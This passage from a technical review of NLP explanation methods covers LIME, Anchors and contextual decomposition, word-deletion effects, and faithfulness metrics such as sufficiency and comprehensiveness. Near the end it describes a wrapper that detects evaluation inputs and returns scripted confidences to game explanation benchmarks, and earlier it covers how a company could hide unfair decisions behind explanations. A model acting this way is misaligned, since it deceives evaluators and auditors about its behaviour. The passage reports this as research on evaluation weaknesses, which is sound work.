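Recent direct comparisons are scarce. *ProfileXAI* (2025) compared LIME, Anchors and SHAP on tables with 13 to 16 variables, including heart-disease data. LIME had the lowest infidelity, which measures how badly an explanation predicts the effect of changing the input. Anchors gave the briefest explanations for engineers. SHAP scored highest on a satisfaction questionnaire, and Anchors came last by a small margin. Results on so few variables are a poor guide to text, where a review can have hundreds of words and their order matters.

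A search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that tests contextual decomposition beside both LIME and Anchors. Carter and colleagues set contextual decomposition aside in 2018 because they considered it specific to one family of models and suited only to experts. The tests published by the groups of Murdoch, Arras and Jin compare it mostly with gradient and occlusion methods, so there is no common experiment for ranking LIME, Anchors and contextual decomposition.

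## How deleting and replacing words affects an explanation

LIME and Anchors both assess a word by running the model on texts with other words missing. A classifier trained on film reviews was probably never trained on a fragment like "visually but opaque in mystification", so its output on that fragment depends partly on how it happens to handle broken text. A different rule for removing words can therefore produce an explanation that picks out different words.

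### One sentence, four kinds of altered copy

Seldon's tutorial explains why a logistic regression on word counts labels this review sentence negative: "a visually flashy but narratively opaque and emotionally vapid exercise in style and mystification". The first copy in this table illustrates LIME's rule, and the other three come from the tutorial. The sign □ stands for a placeholder.

| Rule | One altered copy | Question it answers |
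|---|---|---|
| Delete all occurrences (LIME) | a flashy but narratively opaque vapid exercise style mystification | How much does the output rise, on average, when a shortened text contains the word? |
| Placeholder for each occurrence (released Anchors code) | a □ flashy □ □ opaque and emotionally vapid exercise in style □ mystification | Does the label hold when the other words are blanked out? |
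| Similar words of the same part of speech (2018 Anchors paper) | another provably flashy but hysterically bulky and emotionally vapid exercise arounds style and authorization | Does the label hold when related words take the place of the others? |
| Words proposed by a language model | a visually flashy but narratively accessible and emotionally vapid exercise in style and creativity | Does the label hold in other plausible sentences with these words? |

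LIME deletes both occurrences of "and" together, while the released Anchors code can blank out one and keep the other. The sentence has 13 distinct words. LIME removes seven of them on average, and one in 13 of the altered versions it generates is empty. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), a mathematical analysis of LIME on an attention-based model, uses a version of LIME that replaces all occurrences of a word with a placeholder instead of deleting them.

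Lopardo and colleagues point out that, for a TF-IDF model, replacing a word with a placeholder has the same effect as deleting it, because the model has no feature for the placeholder. A transformer does process the placeholder, which has its own vector and keeps the other words in their original positions.

The official Anchors release lacks the similar-word sampling of the 2018 paper, but it can use BERT to fill in removed words. Ribeiro and colleagues described their sampled sentences as coherent, and according to Seldon's documentation, similar words keep more context than a placeholder does. The result can still be far from normal English, as in the tutorial's "provably flashy but hysterically bulky".

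A language model usually produces more natural sentences, but its replacements depend on the words that remain. If "vapid" stays, unflattering words become more likely in the gaps, so the measured precision partly reflects the language model's associations. In the tutorial, the language model also never replaces "and", "a", "but" or "in", so every copy keeps the contrast that "but" sets up, even though "but" isn't in the anchor.

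Seldon ran Anchors on the sentence with each kind of replacement:

| Replacement | Anchor | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | flashy | 0.99 |
| Similar words, from the 100 nearest | exercise, vapid | 0.99 |
| Similar words, from the 20 nearest and favouring the closest | exercise, flashy | 1.00 |
| Language model, all gaps at once | exercise, flashy, opaque | 0.95 |
| Language model, one gap at a time | flashy, exercise, vapid | 0.96 |

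The classifier is the same in every row. With placeholders, "flashy" alone is enough to keep the negative label, although it is the closest word to praise in the sentence. The anchors are longer under the other rules because a new word adds its own coefficient to the classifier's sum, while a placeholder adds nothing. "Flashy" alone does not keep the label when the new words are complimentary. For example, one copy that the classifier labelled positive contains "deeply enjoyable exercise in imagination".

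Replacing a word adds evidence as well as removing it, so it is a harder test than deleting the word. But if every substitute is close in meaning to the original, the classifier's input barely changes, and a weak anchor can pass.

Each result comes from a single run on one sentence, so some of the differences may be due to the software's partly random choice among short anchors. Lopardo and colleagues also report that their results for Anchors held when BERT supplied the replacements, so the replacement rule doesn't always matter this much.

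### Confident answers to nonsense

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, tested how much of a text they could delete without changing a model's prediction. Their procedure, input reduction, measures the importance of word $x_i$ by the drop in the probability of the predicted label *y* without it:

$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

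Input reduction repeatedly deletes the least important word and recalculates the importance of the remaining words, stopping when any further deletion would change the prediction. Feng and colleagues approximated the importance scores with gradients and used beam search to find the shortest reduced inputs.

They applied it to three tasks with two inputs each, and shortened only one of them. In SQuAD, a model answers a question from a paragraph, and they shortened the question. In SNLI, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither (neutral), and they shortened the second sentence. In VQA, a model answers a question about a picture, and they shortened the question. The shortened inputs averaged 2.27 words for SQuAD, 1.50 for SNLI and 2.30 for VQA.

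One SQuAD question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction cut it to the single word "did". The model still gave the right answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

For each task, Feng and colleagues then gave crowd workers 200 examples that the models had answered correctly. One group saw the originals and another saw the reduced versions. The SQuAD figures are F1 scores and the others are percentages.

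| Task | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, second sentence follows | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 |

People did much worse on most of the reduced inputs, while the models' answers stayed the same by design. Their performance hardly changed on the neutral cases, perhaps because "neutral" is a natural answer to a meaningless fragment. When workers chose between a reduced input and one of the same length with words deleted at random, they picked each about half the time.

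This is a problem for any explanation that offers a small sufficient set of words. "Did" is enough to keep the prediction, yet nobody would accept it as the reason for the answer. The model still had the whole paragraph, and a reading model can probably guess a likely answer from a paragraph about Tesla's spending with hardly any question. But Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis, where the model has no second text to draw on.

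Feng and colleagues argue that the fault lies in the model. In one of their examples, the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" and the paragraph mentions two teams. Input reduction deleted "Broncos" first because it was the least important word. This made the question unanswerable, but the model remained confident in its answer. An explanation that leaves "Broncos" unmarked is therefore correct, because the model wasn't using the team's name to choose between the two practice grounds.

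That reply works for "Broncos", where a single deletion is enough to show the flaw. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that if the odd behaviour appears only after several deletions, scores based on deleting one word will not reveal it. A word's importance can also shift abruptly as other words are deleted. In a question about a company that won free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one supposedly unimportant word was removed. Methods such as LIME give each word one weight over many patterns of deletion, so they average over these shifts.

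The flaw also isn't limited to one network or to overtrained models. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI inputs to a network with a different architecture, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. Versions of the SQuAD model saved earlier in training behaved much like the final one.

Further training that rewarded the models for being uncertain on reduced inputs lessened the problem. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed, and the Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. The average reduced SQuAD question grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words, and human accuracy on reduced questions rose from 31.7% to 51.6%. The same training with randomly shortened inputs did not help.

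### Texts unlike the training data

Deleting words from a text can make it out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the model was trained on. A common objection to deletion tests is that we can't tell whether a drop in confidence comes from the missing information or from the strangeness of the shortened text. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection fails for a single trained model, because the deletion did change that model's prediction, and a model trained on such shortened texts would be a different model.

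Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation to reflect how the model learned, from data, to treat words as evidence. When a kind of input never occurred in training, the model's output depends heavily on other things, such as the random starting weights and the settings the designer chose. Hase and colleagues call explanations of such outputs "socially misaligned" because these don't convey what people expect.

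One example is a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. The explanation method replaces the word with a mask token, which never occurred in this training. Suppose two copies of the model, trained from different random starting weights, both give "good" a 0.90 probability of being positive. If the first gives the mask token 0.50 and the second gives it 0.85, "good" has an importance of 0.40 in the first and 0.05 in the second, even if the two agree on every real word.

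This is a good reason not to treat such scores as a record of what a model learned. It matters less to an engineer who wants to know how a deployed model will react to incomplete text, because the model's odd reactions are part of what the engineer needs to know.

Hase and colleagues measured how much five replacement rules disturb a model. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and SST-2 with ten random seeds each, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and recorded how far accuracy fell. Using a mask token, or hiding the removed tokens from the attention layers, did the least damage:

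- Cutting the tokens out, which is LIME's usual rule, cost RoBERTa up to 4.72 points more on SST-2 than hiding them from attention.
- Replacing them with zero vectors cost BERT up to 10.45 points more on SST-2 than using mask tokens.
- Averaging the predictions over replacements from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best rule.

The last result is surprising, because a language model's replacements should look the most natural. Hase and colleagues treat accuracy as a measure of how unfamiliar the altered texts are. That seems doubtful when a language model picks the replacements, since a familiar word can still point to the wrong label.

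Counterfactual Training prepares a model for deleted words by including incomplete texts in its training data. For every text in a training batch, it adds a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and has the same label. Accuracy under deletion improved by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacement rules almost disappeared. Accuracy on normal texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

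Explanations often scored worse after the models were retrained with Counterfactual Training. One score is the fall in a model's confidence when only the chosen words remain, so lower is better. On SNLI, the best sets of words found by random search scored −1.5 on the ordinary models, meaning the models were more confident on the fragments than on the full texts, and 15.4 on the retrained models. Anchors went from 11.9 to 31.0 and LIME from 20.0 to 27.1, so Anchors did better than LIME on the ordinary models but worse on the retrained ones.

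Hase and colleagues infer that unfamiliar fragments make it easier to find sets of words that push a model's confidence to 0 or 1. They still recommend the retrained models because they think an ordinary model only seems easier to explain.

Feng and colleagues train a model to be uncertain about fragments, whereas Hase and colleagues' Counterfactual Training gives fragments the original label. The two methods partly agree, because a model trained on many random fragments with their labels does best by learning how often each label goes with each fragment, so it should still be uncertain about an uninformative one. But Counterfactual Training might leave the model confident on nonsense found by a deliberate search, since random shortening did nothing in Feng's experiment.

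Both remedies change the model, so neither can be used to explain an existing model's past decisions. A developer can also build a classifier for which post-hoc methods that alter the text give misleading explanations.

### Variation between LIME runs

LIME deletes words at random, so two runs on the same text use different copies and give somewhat different weights. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured this kind of instability for BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT classifiers on three datasets. They varied only the number of copies, from 1,000 to 7,000, and compared each explanation with one from the default of 5,000 copies, using a similarity score on which 100% means no difference.

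| Dataset | Mean similarity | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| GB | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| S2D | 84.0% | 72.9% |
| IMDB | 71.5% | 67.3% |

The explanations differed most on IMDB, and Burger and colleagues conclude that longer documents need more copies. With fewer than about 4,000 copies on IMDB, even a small change in the number clearly changed the explanation. The variation levelled off as the number rose. Burger and colleagues criticise an earlier study for using only 500 copies, because using so few greatly exaggerates LIME's instability.

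An explanation from 1,000 copies differs from one made with the default 5,000 partly because it is noisier and partly because every run draws new copies, so even two runs at 5,000 would differ. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, and Burger and colleagues don't settle what causes the instability. The figures are therefore a rough guide to how much a user's choice of sample size matters, not to how much two runs with the same settings would differ.

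Fixing the random seed makes LIME return the same weights every time, but this only hides the noise, because another seed would have given different weights. Repeating LIME with several seeds shows which words stay near the top, but each repeat requires running the model another 5,000 times.

### What contextual decomposition uses instead of altered texts

Contextual decomposition runs the network only on the original text, so it avoids confident predictions on nonsensical fragments and needs no replacement words. It also uses no sampling, so the same phrase in the same text always gets the same score.

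Contextual decomposition still needs a point of comparison, because a word's share of a tanh or sigmoid is a difference between two values of the function. Murdoch and colleagues compare partial sums of a gate's inputs, always starting with the bias, so a word's effect is measured relative to the gate's output with the bias alone. If a gate has a bias of 2 and the current word contributes −1, the word's share is σ(1) − σ(2) = −0.15. Without the bias, it would be σ(−1) − σ(0) = −0.23.

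Contextual decomposition removes terms inside the network instead of words from the text. An LSTM begins every text with an empty memory, so when a word opens a text, a gate receives exactly the sum of the bias and that word's term. But a gate never receives the sum of the bias and the earlier words' terms without a current word. Hase's concern about unfamiliar inputs therefore applies to some of these partial sums too, though on a smaller scale.

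Dividing up the network's computation on the original text avoids altered texts, but it cannot show how the network would react to the text without the phrase. The later method by Jin and colleagues, which averages over replacements of the neighbouring words, comes closer to showing this, but it again needs a language model, padding and random sampling.

### Removing words from a language model's context

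Large language models add two complications. Their output is a long series of tokens instead of one label, and the input for each token after the first includes text the model generated.

*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) deletes one earlier word at a time and compares the model's probabilities for the next token with and without it, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. A large divergence may only reflect shifts among tokens unrelated to the word the model wrote. The paper therefore calls a word a "pivot word" only if removing it changes the model's top prediction in a way that involves the word the model wrote. The difference between these two tests is much like that between LIME, which uses the model's probabilities, and Anchors, which uses its labels.

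Deleting a single word from generated text may understate its importance. The model had that word as input when it generated the later words, so they can carry the same information after the deletion, much as the toy text stays positive without "good" because it still contains "not bad". *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), on models that reason about images, also keeps the generated text fixed, because that is the text it aims to explain. It alters only the image and the question, replacing question tokens with padding.

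The number of model runs required also limits these experiments. Testing a ranking of 2,000 tokens by removing them one at a time would take 2,000 runs. *Tracing the Evidence* removes them in at most 20 groups, from the highest-ranked to the lowest, which takes 21 runs, but the test then can't distinguish between tokens in the same group.

Whether to delete or replace words remains an open question for these models. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which evaluates attribution methods on six of them, notes that deleting tokens can shift the input away from normal text. Many implementations therefore substitute a baseline token to keep the length stable, and the ReAgent method substitutes plausible alternatives.

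The removal rule can also favour a method that uses the same rule. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of the tokens at each step. It says that if the test measured the change in probability, the Value Zeroing method should in theory score best, because it also scores tokens by the effect of zeroing features. The paper instead counts how often the prediction flips, which may weaken this advantage.

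Gradient methods compute their scores without altering the text. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly each input token influences a particular raw score, the whole distribution over next tokens, or the model's uncertainty. Two of its methods beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. But the benchmark works by removing tokens, so the result depends on how the six models behave on incomplete text.

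## What faithfulness means and how it is tested

We can test an explanation by removing words and observing how the model's output changes, but only if we know what a good result would prove. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. If a model classifies a review as positive because it contains a certain actor's name, the rationale "a wonderful cast" is plausible but unfaithful.

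Mistaking a convincing explanation for a faithful one can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge may rely on reasons that had nothing to do with the forecast.

An explanation can also be faithful when the model's prediction is wrong, though it may look foolish. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against testing faithfulness with correct labels or people's opinions of the explanations. People can't judge whether an explanation matches the model's process, because if they knew the process they wouldn't need the explanation.

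Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, but the highlights would give no information about which words it used. The 2018 study of Anchors with 26 students is closer to a test of faithfulness, because the students had to predict the model's outputs.

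### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg found that the existing tests rest on three assumptions, which researchers rarely state.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method fails if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions, or if its explanation leads to decisions other than the model's. The toy classifier, which returns "positive" for "good" or for "not" with "bad", is a counterexample to the assumption, because two programs could always give the same answers as each other but compute them differently. One could add up a weight for each word, while the other could look up the answer in a table of the eight possible cases.

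According to the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar. Explanations of two nearly identical texts with the same label should therefore be nearly identical. But "good, bad" and "not, bad" differ by one word and are both positive for different reasons, so faithful explanations of them must differ. Jacovi and Goldberg add that the assumption is more useful for refuting a method than for confirming one, because confirming one would require checking a vast number of inputs. The assumption is also awkward to test on text, because words are discrete and cannot vary by small amounts.

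Tests that delete the highlighted words rely on the linearity assumption, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. "Not bad" is a counterexample, because under the toy rule "not" contributes only when "bad" is also present.

Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it will always be wrong on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore consider it unproductive to keep proving methods unfaithful by counterexample. They call for measuring the degree of faithfulness for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs. For example, LIME might be faithful enough for a review classifier that counts words but not for one that uses word order.

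### What each method has to assume

LIME uses only the model's outputs, so its explanations can count as faithful only if "the same reasoning" means nothing more than giving the same outputs. LIME also assumes that the model behaves linearly near the text, and the R² of its fit partly tests this assumption.

Anchors also works from the model's outputs, but it doesn't need words to contribute independently, because a set such as "not, bad" can qualify as an anchor. It assumes that the words that keep the label in place are the reason for it. It is weakest on the prediction assumption, because two runs on the same text can return different anchors.

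Contextual decomposition can give different scores for two networks with identical outputs, which makes it unfaithful under the model assumption. Its defenders have to reject that assumption, and they have a good case, because a method that describes internal steps should give different results when the steps differ. But they must also assume that the rules for dividing gates and products reflect something in the network. Averaging over a different set of orders changes the scores even though the network is the same, so each score depends partly on convention.

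Sarpong and Commey list another test, which checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for a baseline. They note that methods whose scores are designed to add up this way pass automatically, and contextual decomposition likewise passes its sum check automatically.

A definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the dependence on a test explicit. An attribution is faithful only relative to a model, a family of interventions (such as deleting words) and a tolerance, and it must meet two conditions:

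- Agreement: the scores predict the effects of those interventions within the tolerance.
- Validity: the model's training prepared it for the altered inputs.

Under this definition, LIME's faithfulness depends partly on the classifier it explains. An ordinary classifier fails the validity condition if its training data included no texts with missing words, even if LIME's weights predict its outputs well.

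### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The most widely used tests are the two that DeYoung and colleagues adopted for the ERASER benchmark. Let *x* be the text, *r* the rationale, and $m(x)_j$ the model's probability for the label *j* that it predicted. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$
$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the rationale. Sufficiency measures the probability lost when only the rationale remains, so a low score is good, despite the name. Comprehensiveness measures the probability lost when the rationale is missing, so a high score is good. Both range from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that the model became more confident.

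Papers don't always follow these conventions. Some reverse the sign of sufficiency, and *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) gives the right formulas but swaps their descriptions in the text.

For the toy text "Good, not bad", with 1 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", the scores are:

| Rationale | Sufficiency (0 is ideal) | Comprehensiveness (1 is ideal) |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0 | 0 |
| not, bad | 0 | 0 |
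| good, not | 0 | 1 |
| good, bad | 0 | 1 |
| not | 1 | 0 |
| bad | 1 | 0 |
| good, not, bad | 0 | 1 |

A rationale scores well on sufficiency if it contains one complete reason for the prediction, and on comprehensiveness if removing it breaks every reason. The rationale "good" has the ideal sufficiency score but the worst comprehensiveness score, because "not bad" still leads to the same prediction without it. The misleading rationale "good, not" gets a perfect score on both. An anchor is only meant to be sufficient, so a low comprehensiveness score isn't a fault in it. When Hase and colleagues searched for the best possible rationales, they treated the two scores as separate objectives.

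The full text is also perfect on both scores, so the comparison makes sense only if the rationale's length is limited. DeYoung and colleagues handle this in two ways. One is to keep as many top-ranked tokens as people marked on average in that dataset. The other is to average over several lengths:

$$\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\bigl[m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j\bigr]$$

Here $r_k$ is the set of highest-ranked tokens up to the *k*-th cutoff, and *B* is the set of cutoffs, which are the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Sufficiency is averaged in the same way.

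Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, average over every number of top-ranked words, from none to all. Ranking the toy words as "good", "not", "bad" then gives a comprehensiveness of 0.5 and a sufficiency of 0.25. Ranking them as "not", "bad", "good" gives 0.25 and 0.5, which is worse on both. Even the best ranking scores far from 1 and 0, because the average includes the steps at which no words or all words are missing. The best attainable score differs from text to text, so a comprehensiveness of 0.5 on one text may reflect a better ranking than 0.6 on another.

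DeYoung and colleagues used the averaged scores to compare LIME with gradients, attention weights and random rankings on classifiers built from BERT and an LSTM.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, LIME | Comprehensiveness, random | Sufficiency, LIME | Sufficiency, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.187 | 0.058 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| Fact-checking (FEVER) | 0.212 | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
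| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 0.213 | 0.029 | −0.079 | 0.081 |
| Commonsense questions (CoS-E) | 0.223 | 0.072 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 0.437 | 0.081 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

LIME beat all three alternatives on both scores in all five datasets. This is evidence that its top words affect these models, though the test suits LIME because both the method and the scores rely on deleting words. The poor sufficiency on e-SNLI is probably partly due to its short inputs. They average 16 tokens, and 1% or 5% of 16 is less than one token, so some of the cutoffs leave the model with almost nothing.

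### Models with a known answer

Instead of relying on a score, an experimenter can build a model whose reason is known. The 2016 recall test of LIME did this with classifiers that used at most ten words. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) describes a procedure that works for any network:

1. Take copies of some training texts, insert a special token, and let that token determine the label.
2. Train one model on the original data and another of the same design on the mixture. They should do about equally well on ordinary texts.
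3. Test the second model on texts that all contain a shortcut token. If it predicts the shortcut's label, the experimenter can take the token to be the most important word.
4. Check whether each explanation method ranks the token at the top.

This test needs no human opinion about which words ought to matter. But a single decisive token is the easiest thing for a word-scoring method to find, so passing is weak evidence that the method can handle "not bad", or a review whose sentiment is spread over twenty words. The choice of planted problem can also decide the outcome. Contextual decomposition scored almost perfectly on the addition task of Arras and colleagues but failed on subtraction.

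*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* applies the idea to actors' names, which are closer to the accidental cues that real classifiers pick up. It tests LIME and integrated gradients as detectors alongside a new method, Head-based Token Attribution. This method finds the attention heads relevant to the prediction, then splits their computation into a score for each token. Like contextual decomposition, it needs access to the network's internals.

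### Checking explanations from outside

All of these tests assume that the tester can run the model at will, but people who receive explanations usually can't. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, consider a company that screens job applications with a model and explains each decision. The company controls both the model and the explanation software, so it could make unfair decisions look fair. They ask whether the applicants, or a regulator, could detect this by pooling the decisions and explanations the applicants received.

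Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat an explanation of an input *x* as a pair consisting of a region around *x* and a simple classifier meant to match the model there. For an anchor, the region contains every input that satisfies the rule, and the simple classifier always returns the same label. For LIME, the simple classifier is roughly a linear model. An explanation is bad if its classifier disagrees with the model on more than a share γ of the real inputs in the region. An auditor has to estimate how many explanations are bad from a random sample of inputs, the model's decisions on them and the company's explanations, and can't choose which inputs to submit.

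The crucial quantity is the locality λ, the smallest share of the data that any explanation's region covers. To check an explanation, the auditor needs other inputs from its region, and small regions rarely contain any. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditor there is a model and an anchor-like explainer for which the estimate is wrong with probability at least 1/3, if the number of inputs is at most

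$$n \le \frac{a}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1 - b\epsilon}}$$

Here ε is the larger of the two errors the auditor will tolerate, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, and *a* and *b* are constants. The required data therefore grows roughly as 1/λ. The paper also gives an auditing procedure whose data requirement grows as 1/λ, so the bound is close to the best possible.

The region an explanation covers can be extremely small. In one constructed example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the middle sphere has the opposite label from the other two. Any linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere is wrong on at least a sixth of its region, or its region covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where *d* is the number of features. With 20 features, that limit is less than one input in a billion.

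The theorem's conditions limit how far it applies to text. It requires $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ below 1/48, γ below 1/3 and λ below $\epsilon_2^2$. It also requires every input to have some feature whose exact value has zero probability of recurring. Measurements such as height meet this condition, but a list of which words are present does not. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so many honest explanations may still be easy to check.

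An anchor is hard to check on real reviews if few of them contain all its words. Suppose one review in 10,000 does. Confirming a precision of 95% takes 59 matching reviews without an exception, so the auditor would need about 590,000 reviews. A failed check wouldn't prove cheating, because the software's precision guarantee covers altered copies of one text, not real reviews.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model. An auditor who could submit altered texts could rerun LIME or Anchors, but would also need the model's weights to check contextual decomposition. The two researchers also stress that passing their audit is necessary for trust but not sufficient.

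### Scores on transformers and language models

The earlier LIME study by Heyen and colleagues also measured comprehensiveness. They tested four sizes of DeBERTaV3 (22 to 304 million parameters) on 100 texts from each of three datasets, removing the top 10%, 30% and 50% of tokens.

| Dataset | Extra small | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.796 | 0.823 |
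| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 0.726 | 0.724 | 0.764 | 0.778 |
| Commonsense questions (CoS-E) | 0.304 | 0.316 | 0.356 | 0.391 |

The largest model scored highest each time, which Heyen and colleagues interpret as a sign that LIME is more faithful to larger models. The evidence is weak on MNLI, where the gap between the smallest and largest models is 0.038 and each figure has a standard error of more than 0.02. The rise on CoS-E is clearer, but larger models may score higher there just because they are more confident, since comprehensiveness can't exceed the model's original probability for its label.

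Heyen and colleagues also found that sentence pairs labelled "neutral" scored lower than contradictions. Removing the important words from a neutral pair often leaves another neutral pair, so the score is low even if the explanation is right. Toy texts with a negative label have the same problem, since no deletion can make them positive.

In larger models, faithfulness scores can change while accuracy stays stable. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, applied LIME and Kernel SHAP to five language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They used 200 texts from each of eight datasets and three random seeds, and removed up to 16 attention layers one at a time. Accuracy often changed little. Llama-2's accuracy on a set of easy science questions, for example, fell from 76.3% to 74.2% after eight layers were removed. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness often got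 worse, and they fluctuated even where accuracy was stable.

Tropeano and colleagues describe this as a loss of faithfulness. The scores can't show whether LIME became worse at finding the important words or the smaller models came to depend on more words at once, which would also lower comprehensiveness for a short list. The researchers ranked tokens in the task prompt as well as the text, so some of the tokens they removed may have belonged to the instructions. Removing instructions can change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to the text.

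*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compared five methods on 100 texts with a language model of 0.8 billion parameters. The three that fit a surrogate model to many altered copies of each text (LIME, Kernel SHAP and a variant called S1-SHAP) consistently beat random scores and deleting one word at a time. The order among these three changed with the task. S1-SHAP had the highest comprehensiveness in one e-SNLI set-up, at 0.664. In a medical triage task, LIME had the highest comprehensiveness, at 0.455, while S1-SHAP had the best sufficiency, at −0.124 against −0.096 for LIME. The negative values mean the model was more confident with only the selected words than with the whole text.

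The order also depended on whether the scores used probabilities or log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of a label). When predictions are close to 0 or 1, as in the triage task, a large change in log-odds barely changes the probability, so the choice of scale can affect which words seem to matter.

Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *EvalxNLP*, consider the original scores inaccurate because deleting whole tokens is so drastic. They use "soft" versions that randomly blank out parts of each token's vector, by an amount that depends on the token's importance. They compared eight methods, including LIME, on film reviews with XLM-RoBERTa, a transformer. DeepLIFT, which traces differences in a network's activations back to the input, did best overall on faithfulness. SHAP agreed best with the words people had marked, and integrated gradients gave the simplest explanations. LIME led in none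 of the three categories, though it had led on ERASER's film reviews in 2019 with a different model and different scores.

### Judging a method by the score it optimises

If these scores measured faithfulness, the best explanation would be the word ranking that scores highest, and a computer could search for it directly. Zhou and Shah tested such a search on film-review sentences with RoBERTa. It builds a ranking word by word, keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step, and aims for the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

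| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Deleting one word at a time | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

The search got the best results on both scores at once, so the scores conflict less sharply on real sentences than in the toy text. LIME came close, although it optimizes neither.

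If an explainer searches for the explanation that scores highest on a test, winning that test proves only that the search worked. Zhou and Shah point out that every score has an explainer that is best by that score, and every explainer has a score that puts it first, such as closeness to its own output. Deleting one word at a time is provably the best method under a test of whether removing the top word changes the label, but it would still give all three words in the toy example a zero.

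They therefore looked for signs that the search had exploited the score, and found no strong evidence that it had merely found quirks of the model. The search also did well on average on other deletion-based scores and was competitive on tests with known answers. These results support the method better than its first place in the table does, although they come from one model and one dataset.

Brinner and Zarrieß built both scores into the objective of MaRC, their mask-optimisation method. MaRC gives every word a weight between 0 and 1, blends low-weight words into padding, and adjusts the weights to minimise

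$$-\mathcal{L}(\tilde{x}, c) + \mathcal{L}(\tilde{x}^{c}, c) + \Omega_\lambda + \Omega_\sigma$$

The first term raises the model's score for the label *c* on the kept words $\tilde{x}$, and the second lowers it on the remaining words $\tilde{x}^{c}$. The two penalties favour short rationales and unbroken passages. On film reviews with BERT, MaRC scored 0.028 on sufficiency and 0.518 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.047 and 0.496 for LIME. Without the second term, MaRC's comprehensiveness fell to 0.304.

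Shapley value sampling beat MaRC on both measures, with −0.015 and 0.728. Brinner and Zarrieß find this unsurprising, because that method adds words in random orders and records how the output changes, which is nearly the same operation as the test. The same caution applies to MaRC's lead over LIME. Brinner and Zarrieß also measured the probability of the correct label instead of the predicted one, so on reviews that BERT misclassified, words score well for supporting a label the model didn't choose.

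UNIREX, by Chan and colleagues, trains the classifier itself on sufficiency and comprehensiveness losses, together with the component that selects the rationale. The classifier learns to rely on the selected words, so a good score may reflect a real dependence on them. But a model can also learn to score well without changing how it handles normal texts.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how. They trained a detector to recognise whether an input was a complete text, a rationale alone or a text with its rationale removed. Their wrapper passed complete texts to the original classifier. It returned full confidence in the predicted label for a rationale alone, and zero confidence for a text without its rationale. The table gives comprehensiveness on film reviews, with the top 10% of tokens as the rationale.

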